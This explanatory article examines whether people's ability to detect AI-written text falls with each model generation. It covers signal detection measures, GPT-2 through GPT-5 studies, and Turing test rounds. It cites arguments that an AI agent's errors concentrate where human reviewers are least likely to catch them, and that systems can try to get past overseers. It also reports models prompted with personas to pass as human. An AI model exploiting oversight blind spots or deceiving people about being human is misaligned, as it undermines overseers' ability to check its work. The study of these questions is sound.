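# Does human detection of AI output fall with each model generation, and can the trend be extrapolated?

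## What a detection trend measures and why people want one

Human detection of AI output is the ability of people to tell material that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced from human work, or to tell a flawed AI answer from a correct one. To measure it, researchers ask reviewers to judge a text, picture, recording or piece of code, and count how often they are right. A reviewer is any person whom a study asks to judge an output. When a newer AI system comes out, researchers can repeat the experiment to see whether reviewers do better or worse. A detection trend is the resulting series of scores, one per model generation. A generation is a major release in a model line, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5; larger and smaller versions of one release belong to the same generation.

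People want such a trend for two different reasons. One is concern about deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, among the changes since its January 2025 edition, that AI-generated content has become harder to tell from real content. This is a claim about a trend, and the report connects the change with impersonation.

The other reason for wanting a trend is that people check what AI systems do. Developers train current models partly on human judgments. Judges say which results they prefer, and training pushes the model towards those. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the ways judges can introduce systematic error into that process. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper on handing AI safety research to AI agents, argues that optimisation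 pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If reviewers also get worse at catching mistakes as models improve, anyone who plans to rely on human checks would want to know how fast this happens and where it stops.

### From a few measurements to a forecast

The argument from past experiments to future systems goes like this:

1. Measure how well reviewers detect the output of several model generations, keeping the items, the question and the kind of reviewer the same.
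2. Plot the scores against a capability scale, that is, some measure of model strength such as the number of parameters, the release date or a benchmark index.
3. Fit a line or curve to the points and extend it past the newest model.
4. Read off the score for a system whose abilities exceed the reviewers' own, and take it as a forecast of how people would fare in overseeing that system.

A plot of detection scores describes only past results. Extending the line assumes that whatever lowered the scores will keep lowering them in the same way. What counts as "the same way" depends on the scale, since a line that is straight against release dates may well bend against parameter counts. Treating the extended line as a forecast of oversight also assumes that the experiment measured the skill that oversight requires.

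Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) formalize a version of this reasoning in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker reviewers, human or AI, to supervise stronger systems. The paper's model treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, as in chess, and the difference between the two ratings gives the probability that the overseer wins. As a player's general capability increases, its rating is flat at first, while the player is too weak to play at all, then rises linearly, then flattens once more capability brings no further benefit.

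The overseers in that work are AI models, which improve from release to release just as their opponents do. Human reviewers stay roughly the same, apart from whatever they learn, so a human detection trend mainly reflects change on one side of the game. The flat stretches matter here too, because a researcher whose three points all lie on the slope can't tell from them where the slope ends.

Even if detection falls from one model generation to the next, the fall may not extrapolate to systems that nobody has built yet. Scores could drop steadily over three generations and still be a poor guide to the fourth, because the drop came from some feature of the outputs that has since disappeared, or because the scores cannot fall any further.

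### Who made it, and whether it is wrong

Both questions need asking twice, because experiments on "detection" measure two different abilities.

Authorship detection is judging whether a human or an AI produced something. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), reviewers read a short story about a social situation, such as a deception or a misunderstanding, and two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model. The instructions tell them to pick out either the human's answer or the AI's. The researchers kept only answers that had earned full marks for correctness, so that reviewers couldn't find the AI by looking for a mistake. The experiment therefore tests only authorship detection, not error detection. The well-known experiment with news articles by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, also tests authorship detection.

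Error detection is judging whether an output is correct or flawed. For example, a programmer who receives a function from an AI coding assistant has to decide whether it contains a bug. She already knows an AI wrote it, and being able to recognize an AI's prose style doesn't help her judge whether the code works.

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, scores participants separately on how well they judge an article's origin (human or machine) and its veracity (true or fake). A participant can correctly suspect that a machine wrote an article and still believe the false story in it, or mistake a true machine-written article for human work without being misinformed.

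People's ability to recognize AI output and their ability to find errors in it need not change together as models improve. A model's answers might become indistinguishable from human ones because they no longer contain odd mistakes, which leaves an overseer less to catch. They might also become indistinguishable because the remaining mistakes look like ones a competent person would make, which makes them harder to catch. An authorship trend would look the same in both cases. This is a problem because most of the available data concern authorship, while oversight depends on finding errors.

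### Hits, false alarms and the leaning of the reviewer

For either ability, the simplest score is the share of correct verdicts, but that score combines how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart with how readily they give one answer. Psychologists met the same problem in studies of hearing and vision, and they use signal detection theory to separate the two.

Targets are the items a reviewer should flag, such as AI items in an authorship test or flawed items in an error test. The hit rate is the share of targets the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets the reviewer flags. Measuring detection requires both rates, because a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. For the same reason, an experiment that shows people only AI texts cannot establish how well they detect AI text.

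Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard way to combine the two rates. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

and the criterion is

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

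Sensitivity, or d-prime, measures how far apart targets and non-targets lie in the reviewer's impression of them. A d-prime of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures which answer the reviewer leans towards regardless of the item. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards flagging, a positive c means the reviewer leans against it, and 0 means no lean.

An invented example shows why both are necessary. Two groups of reviewers check the same 200 AI answers, of which 100 are flawed.

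| | Flawed answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Verdicts right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 70% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Group B | 95 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 70% | 1.52 | −0.89 |

Both groups judge 140 of 200 answers correctly. Group B is better at separating flawed answers from correct ones, but it flags too freely to be more accurate overall. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, its accuracy would be about 78%. Flagging freely is still sensible if a missed flaw does far more harm than a needless second look, because group B misses only 5 flawed answers, while group A misses 30.

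Suppose group A now moves on to a newer model whose answers sound more assured. Its reviewers are as able as before, so d′ is unchanged, but they are more reluctant to object, and c rises from 0 to 0.5. Their hit rate drops from 70% to 51%, which would look like a collapse of detection between two generations on a plot of hit rates. Accuracy would fall by only about two points, because false alarms fall as well. Similarly, quality-control inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. That finding led to remedies that would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause.

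The lean can also come from the experiment itself. The training session in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, which could teach people to answer "AI" more often. To address this, the study computed d′ and c from the tests before and after training.

d′ has weaknesses of its own. It is independent of the reviewer's lean only if impressions of targets and of non-targets both follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal widths as especially doubtful for some tasks. The formula also breaks down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, since z is then infinite. A common repair adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts, and one item to each total, before dividing. With thousands of verdicts this hardly matters. With ten per reviewer it can shift the result noticeably.

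### Why raw scores from different formats do not line up

Some experiments show one item at a time and ask whether it is the target. Others show two items side by side and ask which one is the target. The paired format is easier, by an amount that follows from the theory.

Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how machine-like each item is, and these impressions average d′ standard deviations higher for AI items than for human ones. Given a single item, the reviewer compares the impression with an internal threshold. Given a pair with one item of each kind, the reviewer compares the two impressions with each other. The first impression minus the second averages +d′ when the AI item comes first and −d′ when it comes second, a gap of 2d′. This difference is also noisier than a single impression, with a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1. Dividing the gap by that standard deviation gives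 2d′/√2 = √2 × d′.

To score a paired test, researchers usually count the answer "first" as a hit when the target is first and as a false alarm when it is second. The ordinary formula for d′, the difference between the z-scores of those two rates, then gives √2 (about 1.41) times the value the same reviewer would get in a one-item test. Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of course notes from the University of Birmingham, corrects for this by dividing by √2. Zhao and colleagues use the uncorrected difference. This doesn't affect comparisons within their study, but their d′ values need to be divided by √2 before they are compared with values from a one-item test.

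Percentages have the same problem. A reviewer with a one-item d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer gets about 69% right when judging items one at a time and about 76% right when judging them in pairs. If the experiment on an older model used pairs and the one on its successor used single items, the trend would show a seven-point fall even if reviewers' ability had not changed.

The conversion assumes that a reviewer's sensitivity is the same in every format. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) builds its vision tests on this assumption, which seems reasonable for faint patterns on a screen. It is less obviously safe for prose, because a reviewer with two answers to the same question can compare them. No factor converts the bias measure, c, because, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains,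 bias is a preference for a position in a paired test but for an answer in a one-item test.

Chance level, the score that guessing would give, also varies with the format. It is 50% when there are two equally frequent answers, and one in m when the reviewer picks one target out of m items. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which a ten-sentence passage begins as human writing and may switch to a machine's, and the player has to find the sentence where it switches. Chance in that game is 10%, so a score of 30% would be three times chance, but the same score would be well below chance in a yes/no test with equally frequent answers.

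All this makes averages over mixed studies hard to use. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of people's ability to recognise AI content, averages accuracy across its studies, weighting by sample size, and acknowledges that their methods differ substantially. Such an average may fairly summarise a literature, but as a point on a trend line it would mix changes in the models with changes in the tests.

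### At chance and below it

Reviewers at chance have a d′ of about 0, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons. In a failure of encoding, human and AI answers overlap so closely that they contain no usable cues to their source, and no reviewer could do better. In a failure of readout, the cues are present but the reviewer does not use them, so training, a better tool or a different reviewer might raise the score. Verdicts alone cannot separate the two cases, so Zhao and colleagues also test whether a statistical model can identify the source from measurable features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. The same distinction applies to spotting mistakes, which may leave no trace on the page or may be visible but missed because the reviewer is checking the wrong thing.

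A score reliably below chance, unlike a score at chance, is evidence that reviewers are picking up a real difference between human and AI output but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. For instance, they may take long answers for human ones when the long answers come from the model. Someone who is right 35% of the time in a paired test could be right 65% of the time by reversing every verdict.

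Detection can look worse than chance when it isn't, for two reasons. The first is luck, since someone guessing on 40 texts could easily get only 45% right. The second is that the hit rate may be reported alone. Reviewers who flag 40% of AI texts may seem to do worse than a coin flip, but if they flag only 20% of human texts, their d′ is about 0.6, which is better than chance, and they are just cautious about calling a text AI.

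Judges who score below chance accept flawed answers more often than correct ones, perhaps because the flawed ones sound more certain. If those judges were overseeing a model, their feedback would train it in the wrong direction. Fitting a curve that levels off at 50% means assuming that scores never fall below chance.

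## Written text judged under one protocol

Models are easiest to compare when the instructions, format and scoring stay the same and only the model changes. Four sets of experiments with written text come reasonably close to that. Together they cover models from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. The work from 2019 to 2021 tested models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but it still matters because the best-known downward trend in human detection comes from it.

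### Eight sizes of GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could tell news articles written by these models from real ones. They took 25 articles from newser.com and gave each model the headlines and subtitles, along with three other news articles as examples. Each model wrote five versions of every article, and a program kept the one closest in length to the original, so nobody could pick the most convincing version by hand.

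About 80 people in the United States judged each model. Each person read 25 articles, about half of them real. For each story, half the group saw the real version and the other half saw the generated one. They answered on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The score is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know". To check that people were making an effort, the researchers also had a group judge articles from a deliberately bad model, which had 160 million parameters, no example articles and extra randomness in its word choice.

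| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | "I don't know" | People excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% | 7 of 76 |
| GPT-3 Small (125 million) | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% | 7 of 80 |
| GPT-3 Medium (350 million) | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% | 7 of 80 |
| GPT-3 Large (760 million) | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% | 24 of 81 |
| GPT-3 XL (1.3 billion) | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% | 14 of 79 |
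| GPT-3 2.7B | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% | 11 of 80 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% | 5 of 76 |
| GPT-3 13B | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% | 13 of 81 |
| GPT-3 175B | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% | 9 of 80 |

Accuracy falls by 24 points from the smallest model to the largest, but 15 of those points lie between the two smallest. Without the 125-million-parameter model, accuracy falls from 61% to 52% over a 500-fold increase in parameters. Reviewers also spent more time on each article as the models grew, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the lower scores.

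Accuracy rises from 61% to 68% between GPT-3 Medium and GPT-3 Large (760 million parameters), interrupting the fall even though the model roughly doubles in size. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide between two given groups only about once in a hundred tries, but the table has seven neighbouring pairs, so one of them was more likely to look odd. The group that judged GPT-3 Large was also unusual. The researchers excluded 24 of its 81 members for failing an "internet check question", and no other group lost more than 14. (The appendix prints identical gender counts for four different groups, which suggests copying errors, but the exclusions do add up to the stated total of 97.) A different group judged each model, so any difference in who remained affects the trend. It is unclear from the published figures whether GPT-3 Large wrote worse articles or had sharper reviewers. The paper's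 significance tests don't help, because they compare each model with the bad control, not with its neighbour.

Through the eight points Brown and colleagues drew a power law,

accuracy = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of parameters. Under such a law every tenfold increase in size multiplies accuracy by the same factor. A simple refit to the rounded figures in the table gives a b of about 0.046, so the factor is about 0.90. The curve then runs from roughly 71% for the smallest model to 51% for the largest. It passes five points below the measured score at the small end and more than six points above the score for GPT-3 Medium. It also has no floor at 50%, which becomes a problem as soon as anyone extends it.

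Accuracy on the largest model's articles varied widely around the average. Reviewers were right only 12% of the time about the generated article that fooled them most, a report on a split in the United Methodist Church, and 61% of the time about the one that fooled them least. Brown and colleagues note that scores could drop below 50% if a model consistently wrote more impressive articles than people do. Their score combines answers on real and generated articles, so readers can't calculate a hit rate, a false alarm rate or d′ from it.

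Readers may need more than 200 words to recognise machine text, and the paper cites earlier evidence that people detect it better when they see more of it. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with twelve Reuters world news stories, for which GPT-3 wrote versions of about 500 words. They showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and added comprehension questions to encourage closer reading. Accuracy was again 52% for the 175-billion-parameter model, with an interval of 48% to 57%, against 88% for the bad control. The follow-up left out the seven smaller models, so it supports the earlier result for the largest model but doesn't provide a second estimate of the trend's slope.

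All eight models belong to a single generation. They shared their example articles and headlines and differed mainly in size, so the comparison is about as clean as this kind gets. But it only shows how detection changed with size in 2020. A new release usually also brings different training and a different writing style, which this experiment didn't test.

### Three sizes of GPT-2 on different dates

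A year earlier, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) had compared three sizes of GPT-2, with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. They concluded that people are largely incapable of telling GPT-2's news stories from human ones. However, participants rated how credible the stories were, from "very credible" to "not at all credible", and did not judge who wrote them.

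Measuring whether readers find a text credible is different from measuring whether they can tell that AI wrote it. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, an account of this research for general readers, reports that people could point to grammatical and factual errors in the AI text and still conclude it was authentic. A high credibility score therefore doesn't show that readers missed the errors.

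In the first experiment, the models continued a *New York Times* article about a North Korean ship that the United States had seized. The researchers discarded stories with obvious mistakes and kept the most convincing ones, because they wanted to imitate a propagandist with time to spare. This selection suits their purpose, but it weakens any trend because it removes the errors that separate a weak model from a strong one.

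They also surveyed people about one model size at a time, weeks apart. The paper's *Appendix* (2020) gives inconsistent dates. In its text, the surveys began on 24 July 2019, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model following on 10 August and the 774-million one on 9 September. In its table of respondents, the dates are 1 July for the smallest model, 24 July for the 1.5-billion one and 10 August for the 774-million one. Either way, different people judged each model on different dates, during a summer when the news about North Korea kept changing. The smallest model's stories also all opened with two genuine sentences from the newspaper, while some of the larger models' stories opened with only one.

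The third experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. Each model produced 300 stories, a short program removed stray advertisements and unfinished endings, and about 200 people per model each read a different story on 16 or 17 October 2019. The appendix compares the ratings using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Between the 355-million and 774-million models the gap was 0.61, meaning that the share of readers whose ratings fell at or below some point on the scale differed by 61 percentage points. Between the 774-million and 1.5-billion models it was 0.05, no more than chance would produce. A trend line drawn through the two smaller models would therefore be steep and one drawn through the two larger models nearly flat, although both steps roughly doubled the number of parameters.

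### GPT-2 against GPT-3 in stories, news and recipes

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared two generations, the largest GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3. They collected 50 human texts and generated 50 from each model in three domains: stories that begin "Once upon a time", local news, and recipes. Each text ended at the first sentence break after 100 words. As in the GPT-3 news experiment, both models were first given three human-written examples. For each combination of model and domain, 130 people recruited online judged five texts each on a four-step scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", for a total of 3,900 judgments from 780 people.

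In Clark and colleagues' study, reviewers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when it came from GPT-3. In the table below, the shares of human texts flagged as machine-written and the d′ values are approximations calculated from the study's published figures.

| Domain | Accuracy, GPT-2 → GPT-3 | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
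| Stories | 62% → 48% | 56% → 36% | 33% → 40% | 0.6 → −0.1 |
| News | 57% → 51% | 47% → 37% | 33% → 33% | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| Recipes | 55% → 50% | 40% → 34% | 30% → 34% | 0.3 → 0.0 |

Sensitivity fell in all three domains, so the drop reflects more than a change in how readily participants answered "machine". It was steepest for stories, where GPT-2 had been easiest to detect. For recipes, accuracy with GPT-2 already could not be distinguished from chance, so it had little room to fall. The size of the decline between the same two models therefore differed across the three types of text.

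Reviewers leaned towards "human" with both models, and with GPT-3 they gave that answer about two thirds of the time, although half the texts were machine-written. They stayed about as confident as before, answering "definitely" human or "definitely" machine roughly half the time with each model, so they showed little sign of noticing that their accuracy had fallen to chance.

The evaluators' explanations for their judgments help account for the result. Clark and colleagues labelled 150 of these from the GPT-3 groups. Nearly half of the labels concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter concerned what the text said. One evaluator wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up". GPT-3 wrote fluently and its mistakes tended to be in the content, so checking the spelling was unlikely to expose it. Evaluators also cited the same features, such as formality,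 as proof of both human and machine authorship.

People may have been looking for the wrong things, so the researchers repeated the GPT-3 experiment with 1,170 new reviewers and three kinds of short training. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual mistakes and ignore grammar and style. Another did three practice rounds, with the correct answer and an explanation after each. The third also practised, but on pairs of human and machine texts that began from the same prompt.

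The gain from training was small. Accuracy reached 55% at best, and only practice on single texts did significantly better than no training. That practice added about 9 points for stories, 6 for recipes and 2 for news, but none of these gains was significant on its own. After either kind of practice, people also called fewer texts human, so part of what they learned was to suspect machines more often. The training used only three examples, so the result doesn't rule out that longer training would help more.

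### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same eight stories

The comparison by Zhao and colleagues is much more recent and far larger. Its reviewers compared answers about eight stories from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how people infer what others are thinking. The AI answers came from GPT-4 in the first round and GPT-5 in the second. Neither model was told to imitate a person.

The first round, which tested GPT-4, had 119 pairs of answers, and the second, which tested GPT-5, had 120. Half of the reviewers were asked to pick out the AI's answer and half the human's, and the order of the two answers alternated. Four people judged each pair in each order under each instruction, and nobody judged more than one pair, so the first round required 1,904 people and the second 1,920, or 3,824 in all. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4 and GPT-5, each judging only the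 pairs from its own round.

| Judge and task | d′ with GPT-4's answers | d′ with GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, find the AI answer | 1.36 (1.18 to 1.53) | 0.77 (0.54 to 0.99) |
| People, find the human answer | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.28) | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.48) |
| The GPT model itself, find the AI answer | 0.79 (0.60 to 0.99) | 2.09 (1.87 to 2.29) |
| The GPT model itself, find the human answer | −1.11 (−1.32 to −0.89) | 2.01 (1.79 to 2.22) |

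The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. For people, the intervals of the two rounds don't overlap under either instruction, so luck in the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the fall. If reviewers had no preference for the first or the second answer, the averages correspond to about 77% and 72% correct with GPT-4, and about 66% and 56% with GPT-5. People still did better than chance with GPT-5, but only slightly when they were looking for the human.

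The gap between the two instructions is odd because every pair contains one human answer and one AI answer, so finding one also identifies the other. With GPT-5, the wording changed d′ by 0.50, almost as much as the change of model did under the instruction to find the AI (0.59). Someone who used only that instruction would report that sensitivity fell by 43%, compared with 75% under the other instruction.

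### Weaker cues, or cues that people miss

The fall could mean that GPT-5's answers contain weaker cues (encoding) or that people use the cues less well (readout). To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues described each answer by twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, redundancy, readability and tone. They then trained a logistic regression to identify the human-written answer in each pair from the differences in these features. Its accuracy was 0.983 with GPT-4's answers and 0.925 with GPT-5's, a difference that is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.034).

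The kind of evidence had changed more. GPT-4's answers were identifiable mainly because they were longer than people's, with fewer typing errors and more repetition. For GPT-5, length was much less useful, and the best clues were dense punctuation and, again, the lack of typing errors.

To measure readout, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to people's choices to see which features influenced them. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which they call alignment. Alignment is 1 if people weigh every cue exactly as the classifier does, about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if people give every cue the opposite weight. If only punctuation separates the two sources and a reviewer judges only by length, alignment is 0, however consistent the reviewer is.

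In the GPT-4 round, people's alignment was 0.78 when they looked for the AI and 0.70 when they looked for the human. In the GPT-5 round, it was 0.62 and 0.35. Reviewers still gave substantial weight to length, which had been an excellent cue for GPT-4 but no longer was, and made little use of punctuation and typing errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying rules of thumb that fitted earlier models. In support, they found that frequent chatbot users who were looking for the AI answer had dropped the old length rule, relied on the cues that now worked, and scored higher. The GPT-3 reviewers who checked spelling in 2021 may have made the same kind of mistake, using expectations from a still earlier period.

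The two explanations lead to different expectations for the next model. If weaker encoding caused the decline, the best score any reviewer could reach is falling, and training can only bring people closer to that limit. The trend would continue for as long as models came to write more like people. If poor readout caused it, the score depends on how well the cues people look for match the current model's quirks. It can drop suddenly when a release loses a familiar quirk, recover as people learn the new ones, and even rise if a later model has a conspicuous one. Scores might still fall for a while, but the decline would not be tied to capability, and a curve fitted to them would mostly reflect how fast people had been adjusting.

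The cues became weaker by an amount that could account for a good part of the decline. The classifier lost six percentage points while people lost eleven in one task and sixteen in the other, but this comparison overstates the case for readout because accuracies close to 100% compress differences. The classifier went from about two wrong pairs to about nine. Converted to d′ for a paired test, its accuracies come to roughly 4.2 and 2.9, a loss of about a third, compared with people's losses of 43% and 75%. The classifier's d′ values are rough, since they depend on a handful of mistakes.

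The classifier's accuracy is also a poor measure of how visible a cue is to a person. Anyone can see that one answer is twice as long as the other, but hardly anyone would notice, in a single pair and with no feedback, that one has a few more punctuation marks per hundred words. A model that replaces an obvious cue with several faint ones can therefore be much harder for people to catch, even if the classifier's accuracy is almost unchanged. By the definitions, this is a failure of readout, because the information is in the text, but reminding people to stop judging by length would not fully fix it.

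In one respect, 0.925 is an underestimate of the information in the answers. The classifier's twelve features came from judges' explanations, so it couldn't use a cue that nobody had put into words. Some of the information that seems to have disappeared between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have moved to features outside the list.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges

The AI judges' results are separate evidence that GPT-5's answers remained distinguishable. The classifier had learned from pairs with the correct author marked, whereas the experiment gave GPT-5 only the story, the two answers and the question, and it was still right about nine times in ten. So the answers contained usable cues, even though people told them apart only a little better than chance. GPT-5's weights had an alignment of 0.92 with the classifier's under both instructions.

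GPT-4 had done poorly a generation earlier. When asked for the AI answer, it did better than chance but worse than people, and it strongly favoured whichever answer came first. When asked for the human answer, it scored −1.11, far below chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to answer length. GPT-4 associated longer answers with the AI when asked for the AI answer and with the human when asked for the human answer, although the AI's answers were longer in both cases.

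The table doesn't quite show people getting worse and models getting better at the same task, because the judging model and the material changed together. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 judged the other's answers. The classifier did worse on GPT-5's pairs, which suggests that the improvement is real. But GPT-5 judged only its own generation's writing, and some of its success may come from familiarity with that style. It is unknown whether GPT-5 would do as well with another company's model. The 1,920 model verdicts also came from repeated runs of one model, while the human verdicts came from 1,920 different people.

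All judges, human and AI, had to explain their decisions in writing, and the researchers compared the stated reasons with the weights that predicted the choices. GPT-5's explanations included many of the features that guided its choices, but often had the direction wrong. For example, they listed detail and an analytical tone as signs of an AI author, when both counted towards a human author in its choices. A person who learned to spot AI text from these explanations would learn some rules backwards. On the same alignment scale, GPT-5's reasons matched its choices at about 0.30 under both instructions, significantly lower than the figure for people.

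### How far the GPT-4 to GPT-5 result can be trusted

The most serious weakness is that the human answers changed along with the AI ones. For the GPT-4 round, Zhao and colleagues reused answers that 50 people had written for an earlier study. For the GPT-5 round, they collected a new set by the same procedure. Detection depends on the difference between human and AI answers, so a change in either can affect it. Zhao and colleagues found that AI answers no longer differed in length from human ones, perhaps because GPT-5 writes more briefly than GPT-4, or because the new volunteers wrote more than the old ones. Pairing GPT-5's answers with the old human answers as well, and GPT-4's with the new, would separate the two effects. Until someone does this, part of the fall from 1.36 to 0.77 could be due to the change in human writers.

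How the researchers calculated d′ also deserves a check. They computed it for each pair of answers separately and then averaged over the pairs. For one pair under one instruction there were only eight judgments, four with the target first and four with the target second. To keep d′ finite when all four agreed, they applied a correction. With the usual one, a half added to each count and one to each total, the highest possible hit rate is (4 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.9, and the lowest possible false alarm rate is (0 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.1. Since z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28, no pair can score above

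d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56,

even if all eight judgments are correct.

This cap can't have produced the decline. The correction pulls every score towards zero, high scores slightly more than low ones, so it would make the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look slightly smaller than it was. The small number of judgments per pair is not a great worry by itself either, because the errors largely average out over some 120 pairs and the confidence intervals account for variation between pairs. The cap matters more for the AI judge. GPT-5's 2.09 is close to the maximum, and the same share of correct answers would have given about 2.7 if the researchers had pooled all the judgments before computing d′. The values are therefore hard to compare with a d′ from another study, even after adjusting for the factor of √2 between paired and one-item tests.

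The study used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the researchers ran it as a judge that September. If people took the test around the same time, they'd had only weeks to get used to GPT-5's style, whereas GPT-4's had been familiar for much longer. A readout failure would be worst then. Repeating the GPT-5 round now, with the same pairs and new reviewers, would show whether the score has recovered.

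The study also compares only two generations. It can support the claim that people found GPT-5's answers to eight stories harder to identify than GPT-4's, but two data points can't show whether the change was part of a steady decline in detection or a single step like the one between the two smaller versions of GPT-2.

Adding points from the older experiments doesn't solve this problem. Clark and colleagues' figures, averaged over their three domains, give a d′ of about 0.4 for GPT-2 and 0 for GPT-3. Zhao and colleagues' figures, averaged over the two instructions and divided by √2, give about 0.9 for GPT-4 and 0.4 for GPT-5. In order of release, detection falls to zero, rises to more than twice its starting level, and falls again. The rise is more likely due to the difference in tasks than to GPT-4 being a weaker model than GPT-3. GPT-3 was continuing in the style of three human-written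 examples, while GPT-4 answered a question in its own style, at greater length than a person would and without being asked to sound human.

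## Conversations, faces and voices: where the decline is uneven

GPT-4's answers may have been easy to spot in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues partly because nobody had told the model to write like a person. Researchers who test AI in live conversation have run the same model under several sets of instructions, and changing the instructions sometimes affected the result more than switching to a new model did. Detection of AI-generated faces hasn't declined steadily either. Earlier studies found that people couldn't tell older synthetic faces from photographs, but people recently did well at picking out portraits that image generators had made in 2025.

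### Four rounds of the Turing test

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. In the two-party version, a reviewer exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In the three-party version, the reviewer messages a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have run both versions. Every round included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Because ELIZA never improves, a clear shift in its score would mean that the reviewers or the test had changed.

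*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes the first round, in which 1,979 people played two-party games of up to five minutes on a public website. Each AI partner combined a model with a prompt, the instructions for how the model should behave. The most successful prompt, code-named Dragon, described a young and slightly sassy person who types in lowercase, misspells words, knows little and doesn't try very hard to win. The software delayed the AI's messages to imitate typing. Some players had met only AIs in their last three games and had begun to assume that every partner was a machine, so the researchers removed those games and analysed the remaining 4,730.

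In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people for the second round through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person played one five-minute game. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both ran on a lightly revised version of the Dragon prompt.

The third round switched to the three-party version. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported it in March 2025, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results and adds a fourth round with 15-minute games. In the third round, 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific participants played 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B each ran with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human,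 and added some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to imitate an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Round | AI partner | Taken for human | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, two-party, website | ELIZA | 22% | 1.2 |
| | GPT-4, Dragon prompt | 50% | 0.4 |
| 2024, two-party, Prolific | ELIZA | 22% | 1.2 |
| | GPT-3.5, revised Dragon | 50% | 0.4 |
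| | GPT-4, revised Dragon | 54% | 0.3 |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | ELIZA | 23% | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | 1.1 |
| | GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | 0.5 |
| | LLaMA, minimal prompt | 38% | 0.4 |
| | LLaMA, persona | 56% | −0.2 |
| | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | −0.9 |
| Three-party, 15 minutes | ELIZA | 17% | 1.4 |
| | LLaMA, persona | 56% | −0.2 |
| | GPT-5, persona | 59% | −0.3 |

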